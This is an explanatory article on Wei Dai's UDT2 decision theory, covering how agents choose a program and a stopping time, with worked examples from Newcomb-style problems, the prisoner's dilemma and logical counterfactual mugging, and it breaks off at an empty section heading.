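# UDT2: Wei Dai's sketch of updateless decision-making with limited time to think

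## Why thinking time is a problem for UDT1.1

UDT2 is an informal decision theory in which an agent chooses a program to become and, in the same choice, how long to think before becoming it. The computer engineer Wei Dai sent the sketch to a private mailing list on 25 January 2011. He reposted it on the forum LessWrong in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019), adding that he was no longer satisfied with it. UDT2 is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which agents do what is best according to their prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what they have observed. Dai had already produced two versions, UDT1 in August 2009 and UDT1.1 in February 2010. He proposed UDT2 in response to cases where agents using either version do badly because of how they spend their thinking time.

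### The puzzles behind updateless decision theory

Most decision theories tell an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies how good each possible outcome is by how probable it is given that option, then adds up the results. The theories disagree about what "probable given that option" should mean, and the disagreement matters most when somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent is going to do.

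In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the standard case with two players, each player chooses once, without talking to the other, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. But if both players run the same program on the same input, their outputs must match, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better.

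In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor, traditionally called Omega, presents an agent with two boxes. The open box holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents who "one-box", taking only the closed box, get the million. Agents who take both find the closed box empty. They take both because the closed box is already full or empty when they choose, so the open box seems to add 1,000 dollars either way.

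Counterfactual mugging adds a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because it would get nothing in return. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays.

### From the best output to the best mapping

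Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced UDT1 by putting the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The agent has source code S and an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. It also has a list of world programs, which are candidate descriptions of the universe, and preferences about how those programs run. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine, so by returning Y on input X, the agent determines what every call to S with that input returns. It also determines the behaviour of programs that never call S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

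Tracing those effects requires mathematics that the agent usually can't finish. Similarly, someone can know the definition of pi without having computed its trillionth digit, even though the definition determines that digit. This is called logical uncertainty. Dai assumed a component, the math intuition module, that turns this uncertainty into probabilities, but left open how it works. Dai regarded even taking expected utilities over mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder.

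With the module in hand, UDT1 fits on one line. In the notation of Tyrrell McAllister's note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the expected utility of output Y on input X is

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is how much the agent likes that sequence. M(X,Y,E) is the probability the module assigns to the programs running that way if the agent returned Y on X. The agent returns the Y with the largest total.

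The sum still includes worlds that the input has ruled out, which is why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with 100 dollars. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays on heads ends with 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses averages 100. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying costs 50 dollars in expectation, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of Omega's favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

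The agent can still learn without updating. In another of Dai's examples, it predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white. Given the history of draws, the best-scoring output is the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is also what ordinary Bayesian reasoning would give.

Within months, Dai found a flaw in UDT1 that is unrelated to thinking time. The flaw shows up when Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied, and that one copy is numbered 1 and the other 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

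A UDT1 agent that sees "1" asks what follows from returning A on input 1. The answer depends on what the same code returns on input 2, which the agent hasn't settled. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so the agent may well rate A and B equally. If it breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing. Giving the agent a math intuition module with exactly the beliefs that make the copies choose differently amounts to writing in the solution by hand.

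UDT1.1 removes the difficulty by changing what the agent chooses. It picks a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs (a policy), rated by

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and only then looks up its own input in the winning mapping. For the numbered copies there are four mappings. "Always A" and "always B" earn nothing; "A on 1, B on 2" and its reverse earn 10 dollars for each copy. There is still a tie, but both copies break it before consulting their numbers, so they land on the same mapping and then act differently.

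The flaw can lead to a worse choice even without a tie. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's wiki entry on the subject, describes a case in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats that other answer as independent of its own, and assigns probability *p* to it being "10". Then asking for 10 is worth 10*p* and asking for 20 is worth 20(1 − *p*), so the agent asks for 10 whenever *p* is above two thirds. A UDT1.1 agent asks for 20 because it compares whole mappings from coin results to answers.

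All this coordination takes a lot of computation. Diffractor wrote in *UDT1.01* (2024) that the computation needed for a plain search through the mappings is double-exponential in the number of time steps. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which the agent might have to act, so there are 2^1023 mappings, a 308-digit number. Any real agent would have to stop searching long before it had checked them all.

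Neither formula represents when its computation stops. M takes a mapping and a sequence of histories, but not a number of computation steps, or ticks. An agent that finds its mapping at once therefore gets the same rating as one that finds the same mapping after a billion years. That would be harmless if the rest of the world responded only to outputs.

### Unintentional simulation

Dai's 2011 text begins with a case where thinking time causes a problem. Two UDT1 or UDT1.1 agents, A and B, play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It is common knowledge that A has 10^100 ticks to decide and B has 3^^^3.

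The second number is in Knuth's up-arrow notation, where each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27. 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, with that many 3s. 10^100 is tiny by comparison, so B can run A's entire computation using only a tiny fraction of the computation available to it.

Dai gave no payoffs, but with the ones above the failure goes like this:

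1. Early on, B doesn't know what A will do, and its math intuition module treats the two outputs as correlated, since the agents reason in similar ways. If the probability that A's move matches B's is *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* to B and defecting is worth 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is ahead as long as *p* is above 5/7.
2. The module keeps running, because its job is to refine its probabilities. Sooner or later it works through A's computation and has a proof of A's output.
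3. The correlation is now gone. A's move has probability 1 whatever B does. If A cooperates, B compares 3 with 5; if A defects, B compares 0 with 1. B defects in both cases.
4. A can't simulate B. It may still be able to prove, in a few lines, that any agent built like B and with that much time will end up at step 3. (A short proof can cover a very long computation.) A then compares 0 with 1 and defects too.

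Each gets 1, where 3 was available. If A fails to foresee step 3 and cooperates, A gets 0.

The simulation is "unintentional" in that B never decides to run it. B can't choose to refrain from looking, because a UDT1 agent chooses among outputs and a UDT1.1 agent among mappings, and neither chooses what the module does. B's extra time hurts it. With only as many ticks as A, B couldn't finish A's computation and still act on the result, and the correlation at step 1 might have survived.

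Two successful agents would both cooperate. B can't achieve this by promising to cooperate no matter what, because A would then defect to get the 5. B's cooperation has to depend on A's, B has to stick to it even after learning A's move, and A has to be able to establish all this within its own 10^100 ticks. UDT2 starts from Dai's proposal that the agents turn themselves into a suitable program in time.

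### Problems with a single agent

Gary Drescher, who contributed to the same mailing list, reduced this kind of conflict to a version of Newcomb's problem in April 2010. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor exactly, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the closed box is full. It then treats the box's contents as fixed and takes both boxes to get an extra 1,000 dollars. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only 1,000 dollars. A successful agent would take only the closed box and reach that decision in a way the weaker predictor could follow.

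Raw computing power may not be to blame. The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) works through two formal versions in which the agent and predictor both search for proofs. One of them searches without limit in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The other searches only for proofs up to some length, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

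When the agent has ZFC, it can prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. It can therefore prove that one-boxing brings the million, so it one-boxes. If the systems are swapped and the predictor has ZFC, the agent decides to take both boxes whether or not the closed one is full. The predictor quickly proves that the agent will do this, so the closed box is empty. The problem therefore depends on what each side can prove about the other as well as on how long it can compute. A commenter on the post pointed out that the losing agent can't prove that its predictor's axioms are consistent, which arguably makes two-boxing correct in that case, but still found the agent's reasoning worrying.

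In a game from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2015), quoted in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the weaker player is a human. The human and a UDT agent each write down a number, and each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to no more than ten. The human has only heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this, so the best it can do is write 1.

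A natural objection is that these set-ups are unfair, because a proper decision problem should depend only on what the agent would do in each situation, not on how it works that out. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, wanted something close to this, with the environment, including the predictor, represented as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code. Dai replied on 12 April 2010 that this can't be done in general, and gave two more variants of Newcomb's problem.

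In the first, Omega has run an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 ticks and predicts one-boxing if and only if the simulation says "one-box" within that time. The agent gets 10^200 free ticks. To win, it has to say "one-box" before tick 10^100, leaving almost all of its ticks unused. If it is still thinking after that, the closed box is empty whatever it finally decides. It's hard to call this predictor unfair, because it does respond to the agent's output and only imposes a deadline.

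In the second, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it choose one. Omega has used 10^100 ticks, plus any computational shortcuts it could find, to predict the choice, and has put a million dollars in every box except the predicted one. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 ticks and no copy of the predictor's source code. Since the boxes look alike, a UDT1 agent would plausibly use a simple tie-breaking rule, and Omega would predict its choice. A successful agent would base its choice on a calculation that has no shortcut and takes more than 10^100 ticks. If Omega can then only guess, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the empty box.

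Dai wasn't sure at the time whether UDT1 fails on these two problems for the same reason it fails on Drescher's. The agent seems to think for too long in both Drescher's problem and the first variant, but Dai acknowledged that the similarity might be superficial. In the million-box problem, an agent loses by deciding quickly and transparently. An agent with a short fixed limit on its thinking would therefore win the first variant but probably get nothing in the million-box problem.

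## How UDT2 chooses a program and a time to stop thinking

A fixed limit on thinking won't do, so the agent has to choose a limit that suits the problem. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai gets there by making two changes to UDT1:

1. The agent's options are programs it could turn into, where UDT1 has outputs and UDT1.1 has mappings.
2. The time the agent spends deciding counts among the consequences of the decision.

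Dai thought both changes were needed anyway, the first so that an agent can improve itself and the second so that it doesn't waste computation.

### Where the idea came from

Dai had first described unintentional simulation in August 2009, in a comment under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which outlined a rival to UDT. In that version, the players move in turn, and the second has enough computing power to work out the first's move in advance. Dai suspected that the second player might do better if its math intuition module used a strategy that was less than fully accurate. But a UDT1 agent can't choose its module's strategy, so Dai counted the case as another unsolved problem.

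Banning simulation wouldn't have helped, because exact simulation is sometimes the right thing to do. Dai's example, in the same thread, was rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate the other always wins. Yudkowsky thought extra computing power should never hurt a rational agent, because the agent can always use less. One commenter replied that opponents who reason alike may also decide to use less, and that an opponent too weak to simulate the agent has no reason to trust that it held back.

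Dai ended the 2011 text by calling UDT2 the most promising approach to fixing some of UDT1's problems and asking whether others agreed. In September 2013, Vladimir Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* used UDT2's first change, the choice of a program, in a theory named UDT1.5, but left out the choice of thinking time. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the LessWrong repost to 11 May 2019. Dai didn't explain in the repost why he had become dissatisfied with UDT2.

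### The interrupt procedure

Dai wrote that it wasn't entirely clear how to make UDT2 precise, and offered one idea. The math intuition module runs continuously, and every so often the agent interrupts it to ask about statements of the form "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t". As before, S is the agent's source code and X is its input. T can be any program, and t is the time at which the current interrupt ends. In pseudocode:

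```
S(X):
    start the math intuition module
    repeat:
        let the module run for one period, then interrupt it
        t = the tick at which this interrupt will end
        for every program T:
            value[T] = expected utility, by the module's beliefs,
                       if "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t"
        best = the T with the highest value
        if best is not "keep thinking and ask again":
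            return best(X)
```

To self-modify, S just passes its input to T and returns whatever T returns. One of the programs the agent can choose is "keep thinking and ask again", so at each interrupt it compares stopping now with continuing, rather than picking a stopping time from a list. To rate continuing, the module has to predict what the agent will choose at later interrupts.

Dai gave no formula. Extending McAllister's notation gives this reconstruction:

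$$EU_t(T)=\sum_{E} M_t(X,T,t,E)\,U(E)$$

M_t(X,T,t,E) is the probability that the module, as it stands at the current interrupt, assigns to the sequence of histories E if S on input X becomes T at time t. The agent stops thinking at the first interrupt where some program is better than "keep thinking".

Time appears as a subscript because the module's beliefs improve as it runs. It also appears as the t inside the brackets because the stopping time is a fact about the world, which a predictor with a deadline, for example, will respond to.

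The agent chooses when to stop deliberating. Later writers often describe this as choosing "when to stop updating". It is the same choice, because the agent learns logical facts by running the module, and its beliefs when it stops determine which T it becomes. T can still do a lot of computing afterwards and respond to what it finds, but the agent already settled how T would respond when it chose T.

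### Program K

Dai's starting point was a program for the prisoner's dilemma between A, with 10^100 ticks, and B, with 3^^^3. The program, K, simulates the original agents A and B. It cooperates if both of them turn into K within some time limit, and otherwise it defects. (K's definition mentions K, but that does no harm, since a program can contain a description of its own source code.)

Dai didn't work through the payoffs. With the usual ones, and A's payoff first in each cell, they come out like this:

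| | B becomes K in time | B always defects | B always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A becomes K** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A always cooperates** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

In every column, K does at least as well for A as either simple program. If A thinks there is any chance that B becomes K in time, K is strictly better than both, provided that A's becoming K doesn't make B's response worse. A never gets 0, because K only cooperates with an agent that has also become K.

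The time limit has to be well under A's 10^100 ticks. Suppose it is 10^99. A turns into K by then, and K has to simulate up to 10^99 ticks each of A and B. Even if simulating one tick takes four, A has its answer by tick 9 × 10^99. If the limit were 10^100, K might have to simulate that many ticks of B to determine that B hadn't become K, and A would run out of time without answering.

A could never have followed B's reasoning for 3^^^3 ticks. With K, only the first 10^99 ticks matter, and A can run those. This also deals with the 2009 worry about trust. B doesn't have to persuade A that it stopped in time, because A finds out by simulating B.

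B can still simulate A, but doing so no longer leads it to defect. If A becomes K at tick 10^50, B can discover that long before tick 10^99. A UDT1 agent in B's position would have learned A's final move, C or D, and defected against it. This B learns only that A has become K, whose move still depends on what B does next. If B becomes K before the limit, it gets 3. Otherwise, A defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore gets at least 2 more by stopping early, and no number of extra ticks can make up that difference.

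### The numbered copies

The numbered copies earn 10 dollars each if they choose differently. Dai says both should become the program T, "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". This requires their math intuition modules to treat "S, upon input 1, becomes T" and "S, upon input 2, becomes T" as positively correlated, which Dai thought was reasonable to assume.

A positive correlation is enough to make T better than "always return A". Let *r* be the probability that the other copy becomes the same program, and suppose that otherwise it returns A or B with equal probability. Becoming T is then worth 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 + 5*r* dollars to each copy. Becoming "always return A" is worth 5 − 5*r* dollars, because the copies get nothing if both become that program. So T is better for any *r* above zero. The reverse program, "return B if the input is 1, otherwise return A", is worth just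 as much as T, so the copies still need to break ties in the same way.

Dai liked that UDT2 doesn't need UDT1.1's rule of ignoring the input until the end, and thought this might make it a better starting point for bargaining problems. But that rule guaranteed that the copies would coordinate, whereas UDT2 agents coordinate only if the module detects the correlation between them.

### Predictors and deadlines

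Dai thought UDT2 also solves Agent Simulates Predictor and the two Newcomb variants from 2010, but offered the details only on request. The solutions below are reconstructions.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the first interrupt ends at tick 1,000, before the module has simulated the predictor. If the agent becomes the program "take only the closed box" then, the predictor has to follow only 1,000 ticks of reasoning and will probably foresee the choice. This program beats "take both boxes" if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. "Keep thinking" leads to the UDT1 agent's result of about $1,000, so the agent stops thinking and takes only the closed box.

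This depends on the first interrupt coming early enough. If the module had already finished simulating the predictor, it would treat the boxes' contents as certain, and "take both boxes" would be worth 1,000 dollars more. Somebody has to set the length of the first period before the agent starts, so a UDT2 agent doesn't fully choose its own thinking time.

In the first variant, the agent gets a million dollars if it becomes the program "take only the closed box" at any interrupt before Omega's deadline. If it keeps thinking past the deadline, it can get at most 1,000 dollars. So it stops thinking before the deadline, however many of its 10^200 free ticks are left.

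The million-box problem instead requires an output that Omega can't compute in 10^100 ticks. UDT2 can produce one because T can keep computing after the agent stops deliberating. A suitable kind of program appears in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where a commenter proposed it for a rock-paper-scissors tournament between programs with equal computing time. It starts with a number and repeatedly applies SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, until time has almost run out, then divides the result by three and uses the remainder to pick a move. The commenter thought it very unlikely that anyone could find a shortcut.

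To pick a box, the agent would divide the result by a million. SHA-512 wouldn't be good enough because, by the commenter's estimate, its results start to repeat after about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) rounds, and Omega could use the repetition to skip ahead. A similar function with results twice as long should run for about 2^512 (10^154) rounds before repeating.

The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 ticks, and the scrambling has to take more than 10^100 of them, so the agent must finish deliberating within the first 10^50. The scrambling also has to be almost perfectly efficient, because if Omega could run it even one per cent faster, it would finish in time and know the answer. If both conditions are met, Omega can only guess, and the agent's choice is worth 999,999 dollars on average.

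### Gaps in the specification

All these solutions rely on a math intuition module that nobody had specified. The module also has to do more in UDT2 than in UDT1, because it must estimate how other agents would respond to a delay and what its own agent would choose after thinking for longer.

Rating every program at every interrupt is another problem. There are infinitely many programs, and even limiting their length doesn't help much. If A could rate one program per tick, its 10^100 ticks would be enough for all the programs up to 331 bits long, which is about 41 characters of text. K would almost certainly be longer, because it needs both agents' source code to simulate them. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai had described UDT1 as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real agent to do something cleverer. The same presumably applies to UDT2, but the choice of search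 method matters more here because the search takes time and the time affects the result. A slow search could use up A's allowance before A considered K.

Dai wrote that it "seems plausible" that A would choose K, but didn't derive this. To make that choice, A needs sensible conditional beliefs about what would happen if it became each program it is considering, including those it will reject. Slepnev describes how such beliefs can go wrong when they come from proofs. Unlike a natural proof about an action, a "spurious" one first simulates the agent to establish that it doesn't take the action. It can then derive any consequence, however absurd, from the false assumption that the agent does take it.

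The same could happen with K. If A's module could prove that A doesn't become K at tick 10^50, it could also prove that A gets nothing if it does become K then. A might then reject K because of this proof, which would make the premise true. Stopping early makes this less likely, since the module has less time to simulate its own agent, but the procedure doesn't rule it out.

Even two agents with good beliefs who are trying to cooperate could fail, because there are many versions of K. Suppose A becomes a version with a limit of 10^98 ticks and B becomes one with a limit of 10^99. Each program checks for an exact copy of itself, doesn't find one, and defects, so both agents get 1. In Dai's example, B can avoid this by simulating A and adopting the version A chose. That gives A some power over the terms, and so a reason to commit early.

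Two equally powerful agents can't both wait to see what the other picks. If they choose independently among ten equally natural versions, they match one time in ten, and each gets 1.2 on average instead of 3. A version of K that accepted any program with the same behaviour would make matching easier. But no general method can decide whether two programs do behave the same, so the agents would have to agree on which proofs of this to accept.

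## Which earlier beliefs and values the agent decides by

A UDT2 agent picks its program using the beliefs its math intuition module gives it at that moment. Some of those beliefs are guesses about mathematics, and the program may later compute that a guess was wrong. It's not obvious that the program should then keep doing what looked best beforehand. Dai raised this problem in 2012 in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*.

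### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up in control of the universe. Omega explains that it put this agent in charge because the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it would have chosen an agent that wants only staples if the digit had been even. Omega lets whoever is in control make either 10^10 of the item it wants or 10^20 of the item the other agent wants. The paperclip maximiser checks the digit and finds that it is odd. The staple maximiser then asks it to hand over control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit.

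| | Digit odd, paperclip maximiser wins | Digit even, staple maximiser wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner keeps control** | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| **Winner hands over control** | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

Before they knew the digit, both maximisers would have agreed to swap. The paperclip maximiser, thinking odd and even equally likely, would expect 5 × 10^9 paperclips from keeping control if it won and 5 × 10^19 from swapping. The staple maximiser would expect the same numbers of staples. But once the digit is known, a winning paperclip maximiser gets 10^10 paperclips by refusing and none by agreeing, and the loser has nothing left to offer.

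Dai left the question open. If the staple maximiser is right, it's unclear where to stop, since there are also deals the agent would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If the maximiser is wrong, perhaps the agents shouldn't have agreed to swap even in ignorance. Dai's more realistic example was two people building an AI together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI work out the weights later, once it knows how well it can serve each goal.

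In the comments, Nesov at first thought the winner should keep everything. With an ordinary coin, an updateless agent cares about both outcomes, and it learns from the toss only which outcome it is in. A digit of pi is different because the world where it is even doesn't exist. Both maximisers know this, so they can use it when they coordinate.

Dai asked what the agent should do if Omega had described the set-up earlier, before the agent could compute the digit, and offered to replace the agent with an AI that would hand over control. Accepting seems right. Dai said that a UDT1 agent would accept, and that a UDT2 agent would hand over control even without the offer. So if handing over control is a mistake, both theories are wrong. Nesov changed his position several times and ended up confused, and Dai said he was similarly confused. Both saw a resemblance to Agent Simulates Predictor, where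 knowing too much also hurts the agent, but Dai thought the right answer was clearer there.

### A coin made of mathematics

Slepnev moved the problem to a simpler setting, counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). A logical coin is a mathematical fact that the agent can't yet compute. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. The agent will be able to compute the digit by the time Omega asks, but it must choose its decision algorithm before then.

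Slepnev's argument for paying treats a commitment as a program that one AI writes for another:

1. A weak AI, unable to compute the digit, writes a program P that will face the mugging. P has all the computing power it needs, and the winnings go to the weak AI.
2. The only thing the weak AI has to decide is whether P pays when asked.
3. Making P pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds, that is worth $4,950.
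4. A weak AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi therefore writes a P that pays.

P pays even though it is as obvious to P that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4. An updateless theory is meant to make commitments unnecessary by having agents do what they would have committed to. So a strong AI should apparently pay too, and keep using its creators' "logical prior", the probabilities they gave to mathematical statements they couldn't check. Slepnev found this conclusion startling.

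Nesov objected to step 2, since P could compute the digit and let its answer depend on the result. Tyrrell McAllister pointed out that this adds nothing here, because Omega only asks when the digit is even. Another commenter defended paying, arguing that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so agents who always pay do better over many muggings. Nesov replied that this changes the problem, because an agent facing many digits should pay, but the puzzle has only one. How Omega picked the digit may also matter, since if it chose the position at random, the single case looks much more like one of many.

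### Sampling proofs from theories that may be false

In September 2013, Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and worked on it with Paul Christiano. They wanted an agent that pays in the mugging but still computes the digit when someone offers it an ordinary bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes two failed attempts and one that seemed to work.

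They took a logical prior to be a set of probabilities over theories, some of which may be inconsistent without the creators knowing it. For example, one theory could be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another could be Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of the two is inconsistent. This is awkward because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that each action has every possible consequence.

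The first attempt built theories one axiom at a time and checked only for short proofs of a contradiction. It could get stuck at a theory where adding either a statement or its negation allowed a short proof of a contradiction. The second attempt scored theories by how many consistency requirements they met and used the scores to define counterfactuals. Under that definition, Peano arithmetic would counterfactually imply both that it is consistent and that it isn't.

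The third attempt samples proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, and discards the invalid ones. To predict an action's consequences, it looks only at proofs of the form "if the agent does this, the utility is such-and-such" and counts how often each utility comes up. If shorter proofs are more likely to be sampled, natural proofs outweigh spurious ones, which are longer because they have to simulate the whole agent first. For example, if each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of being sampled, a natural proof of 20 symbols comes up 1,024 times as often as a spurious one of 30.

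The inconsistent theory also remains usable because proofs of its contradiction are long. Most of its short proofs assume the axiom about the digit. Proofs that reveal the contradiction require computing a billion digits of pi, so they rarely occur.

Slepnev got UDT1.5 by adding UDT2's choice of a program. It has three steps:

1. Start with a program U that returns a utility, and a probability distribution over theories T1, T2 and so on, which may be incomplete or inconsistent.
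2. The agent A looks for the program B that gives the highest expected value of U, then runs B and returns its output.
3. To get the probabilities for step 2, draw a theory at random and then a valid proof within it. The probability of utility u if A runs B is

$$P(U=u\mid A\text{ runs }B)=\frac{\Pr(\text{the proof shows: if } A \text{ runs } B,\ U=u)}{\Pr(\text{the proof shows: if } A \text{ runs } B,\ U=\text{some value})}$$

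A straight bet shows why the agent has to choose a program. Suppose someone offers a bet on the digit's parity that wins $150 or loses $100, and the agent gives each parity equal weight. If it can only choose between "accept" and "refuse", it accepts blindly. If it can choose a program, it has a better option:

| Program | Straight bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without computing the digit | $25 | $4,950 |
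| Compute the digit, then accept or pay only if it is favourable | $75 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

In the bet, the second program wins $150 under one theory and loses nothing under the other. In the mugging, it never pays, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even. Omega foresees this refusal, so it gives no reward if the digit is odd. The same agent therefore computes the digit for the bet and pays in the mugging.

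Slepnev's UDT1.5 works "given a suitable prior", which Slepnev didn't specify. He thought the proposal might be wrong, so he didn't use up a major version number on it. A UDT1.5 agent's ignorance comes from a logical prior that it takes as given, whereas a UDT2 agent knows less if it stops thinking earlier.

### What would have happened if pi were different

Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had the digit been even, and it's unclear what that means when the digit is odd. The commenter jacobt objected in 2012 that the question has no answer if the agent checks the digit, because it would find that the digit is odd.

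Another commenter had used this gap in 2009 to argue for updating on the digit, and Nesov's reply became the post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. In terms of Slepnev's set-up, the commenter's agent refuses if it finds the digit is even and pays if it finds the digit is odd. When the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent being asked for money. The simulated agent computes the true digit and pays, so the real one gets the reward. When the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100, so it benefits in both cases from using the result of its computation.

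The reply to jacobt proposed comparing proof lengths. If assuming that the digit is even gives a short proof that the agent pays, and any disproof of that assumption is much longer, Omega should conclude that the agent would have paid. This test can give only one answer, because short proofs that the agent pays and that it refuses would together make a short disproof of the assumption. The 2009 commenter's scheme also stops working, since the assumption applies to the agent's own calculation. Under that assumption, the agent finds that the digit is even and refuses, so it gets no reward.

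One reader of the 2012 post asked why an agent should lose out if the digit's value happened to have a very short proof. Another suggested that a statement counts as a logical coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have committed to paying on the "coin" 1 = 1, because everyone would already have known the result.

Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher, wasn't convinced that logical counterfactuals were the right approach. Slepnev wasn't either, but he thought it more productive to explore the idea's implications first.

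Some mathematical facts are also harder to change than others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compared a digit of pi with the fact that there are infinitely many primes. An agent could believe the wrong digit and otherwise think normally, but believing that there are finitely many primes would disrupt its understanding of much other mathematics. Omega would therefore have to define the altered world in a way the agent accepts as fair, and without such a definition, Ngo found paying less tempting. Comparing proof lengths doesn't help much here, because Euclid's proof takes only a few lines. Nesov suggested first asking where and how the agent's thinking depends on a fact, and only then asking what would happen if that fact were different.

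### Ngo's version of UDT2

Ngo's comparison came from a discussion of UDT2 in March 2024. Ngo described UDT2 as a procedure for an agent that now has beliefs Y and utility function U:

1. Go back to some earlier state of belief X.
2. Spend a short time looking for the policy P that maximises U according to X.
3. Apply P to the present beliefs Y, and do what it recommends.

In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai's agent never has to go back and reconstruct its early beliefs. They govern what it does later because it has become the program they favoured. It also chooses when to stop, whereas Ngo's three steps leave open how far back to go and how long to search.

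In Ngo's version, the earlier self is ignorant of almost everything, perhaps even of who it is, but it still knows the agent's present utility function, which Ngo found suspicious. The earlier self could instead choose a policy for every utility function it might come to have, but then it would have to add up the utilities of different possible agents, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo eventually suggested that the agent go back to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs, including its preferences about how its values should change. The earlier self might then tell the present one to change its utility function, which Ngo thought no stranger than telling it to change its policy.

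Nesov replied that UDT2 dates from a time when people assumed that an agent's preferences never change. Going back is a way to preserve the earlier state's preferences, so a present utility function that differs from the earlier one is a bug and should have no effect. Ngo accepted this historical account but wanted a different way of thinking about it.

Martín Soto, another participant, suggested treating utility as an unknown quantity. Dogs or apples are then valuable only as means to utility, and the agent can learn how much utility each provides. Ngo objected that nobody can observe utility directly, so the agent needs some rule for inferring it from experience. Soto agreed, but said that UDT could treat the rule's output as one more observation and carry on as before.

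Soto doubted that real agents work like this, and worried about the bargains it would commit them to. Ngo gave an example much like Dai's from 2012. A paperclip maximiser lives in a world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop maximiser says it would have handed over all its resources if paperclips had been easy and lollipops hard, and asks for the same in return. Ngo was willing to hand over resources in some cases of this kind, but not to a pain maximiser. Soto replied that an agent that maximises expected value has to accept any such bargain its beliefs favour, and that giving the awkward worlds a low probability just to avoid this would only hide the problem.

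Slepnev and the decision theorist Abram Demski later worked out when a fixed prior stops an agent from acting on what it learns about its values. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be in a world where only rainbows matter or one where only puppies matter, and it will find out which. Filling the first world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the second with puppies is worth 90. Always making rainbows is worth 50 on average and always making puppies 45, but making whatever turns out to matter is worth 95, so the AI acts on what it learns.

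This changes if each set of values also applies to what happens in the other world, which Demski called being a "nosy neighbour". If rainbows matter, they now count in both worlds, for a total of 200. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, while making whatever turns out to matter is still worth 95. So the AI fills the universe with rainbows even after learning that it values puppies.

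### Revising the prior

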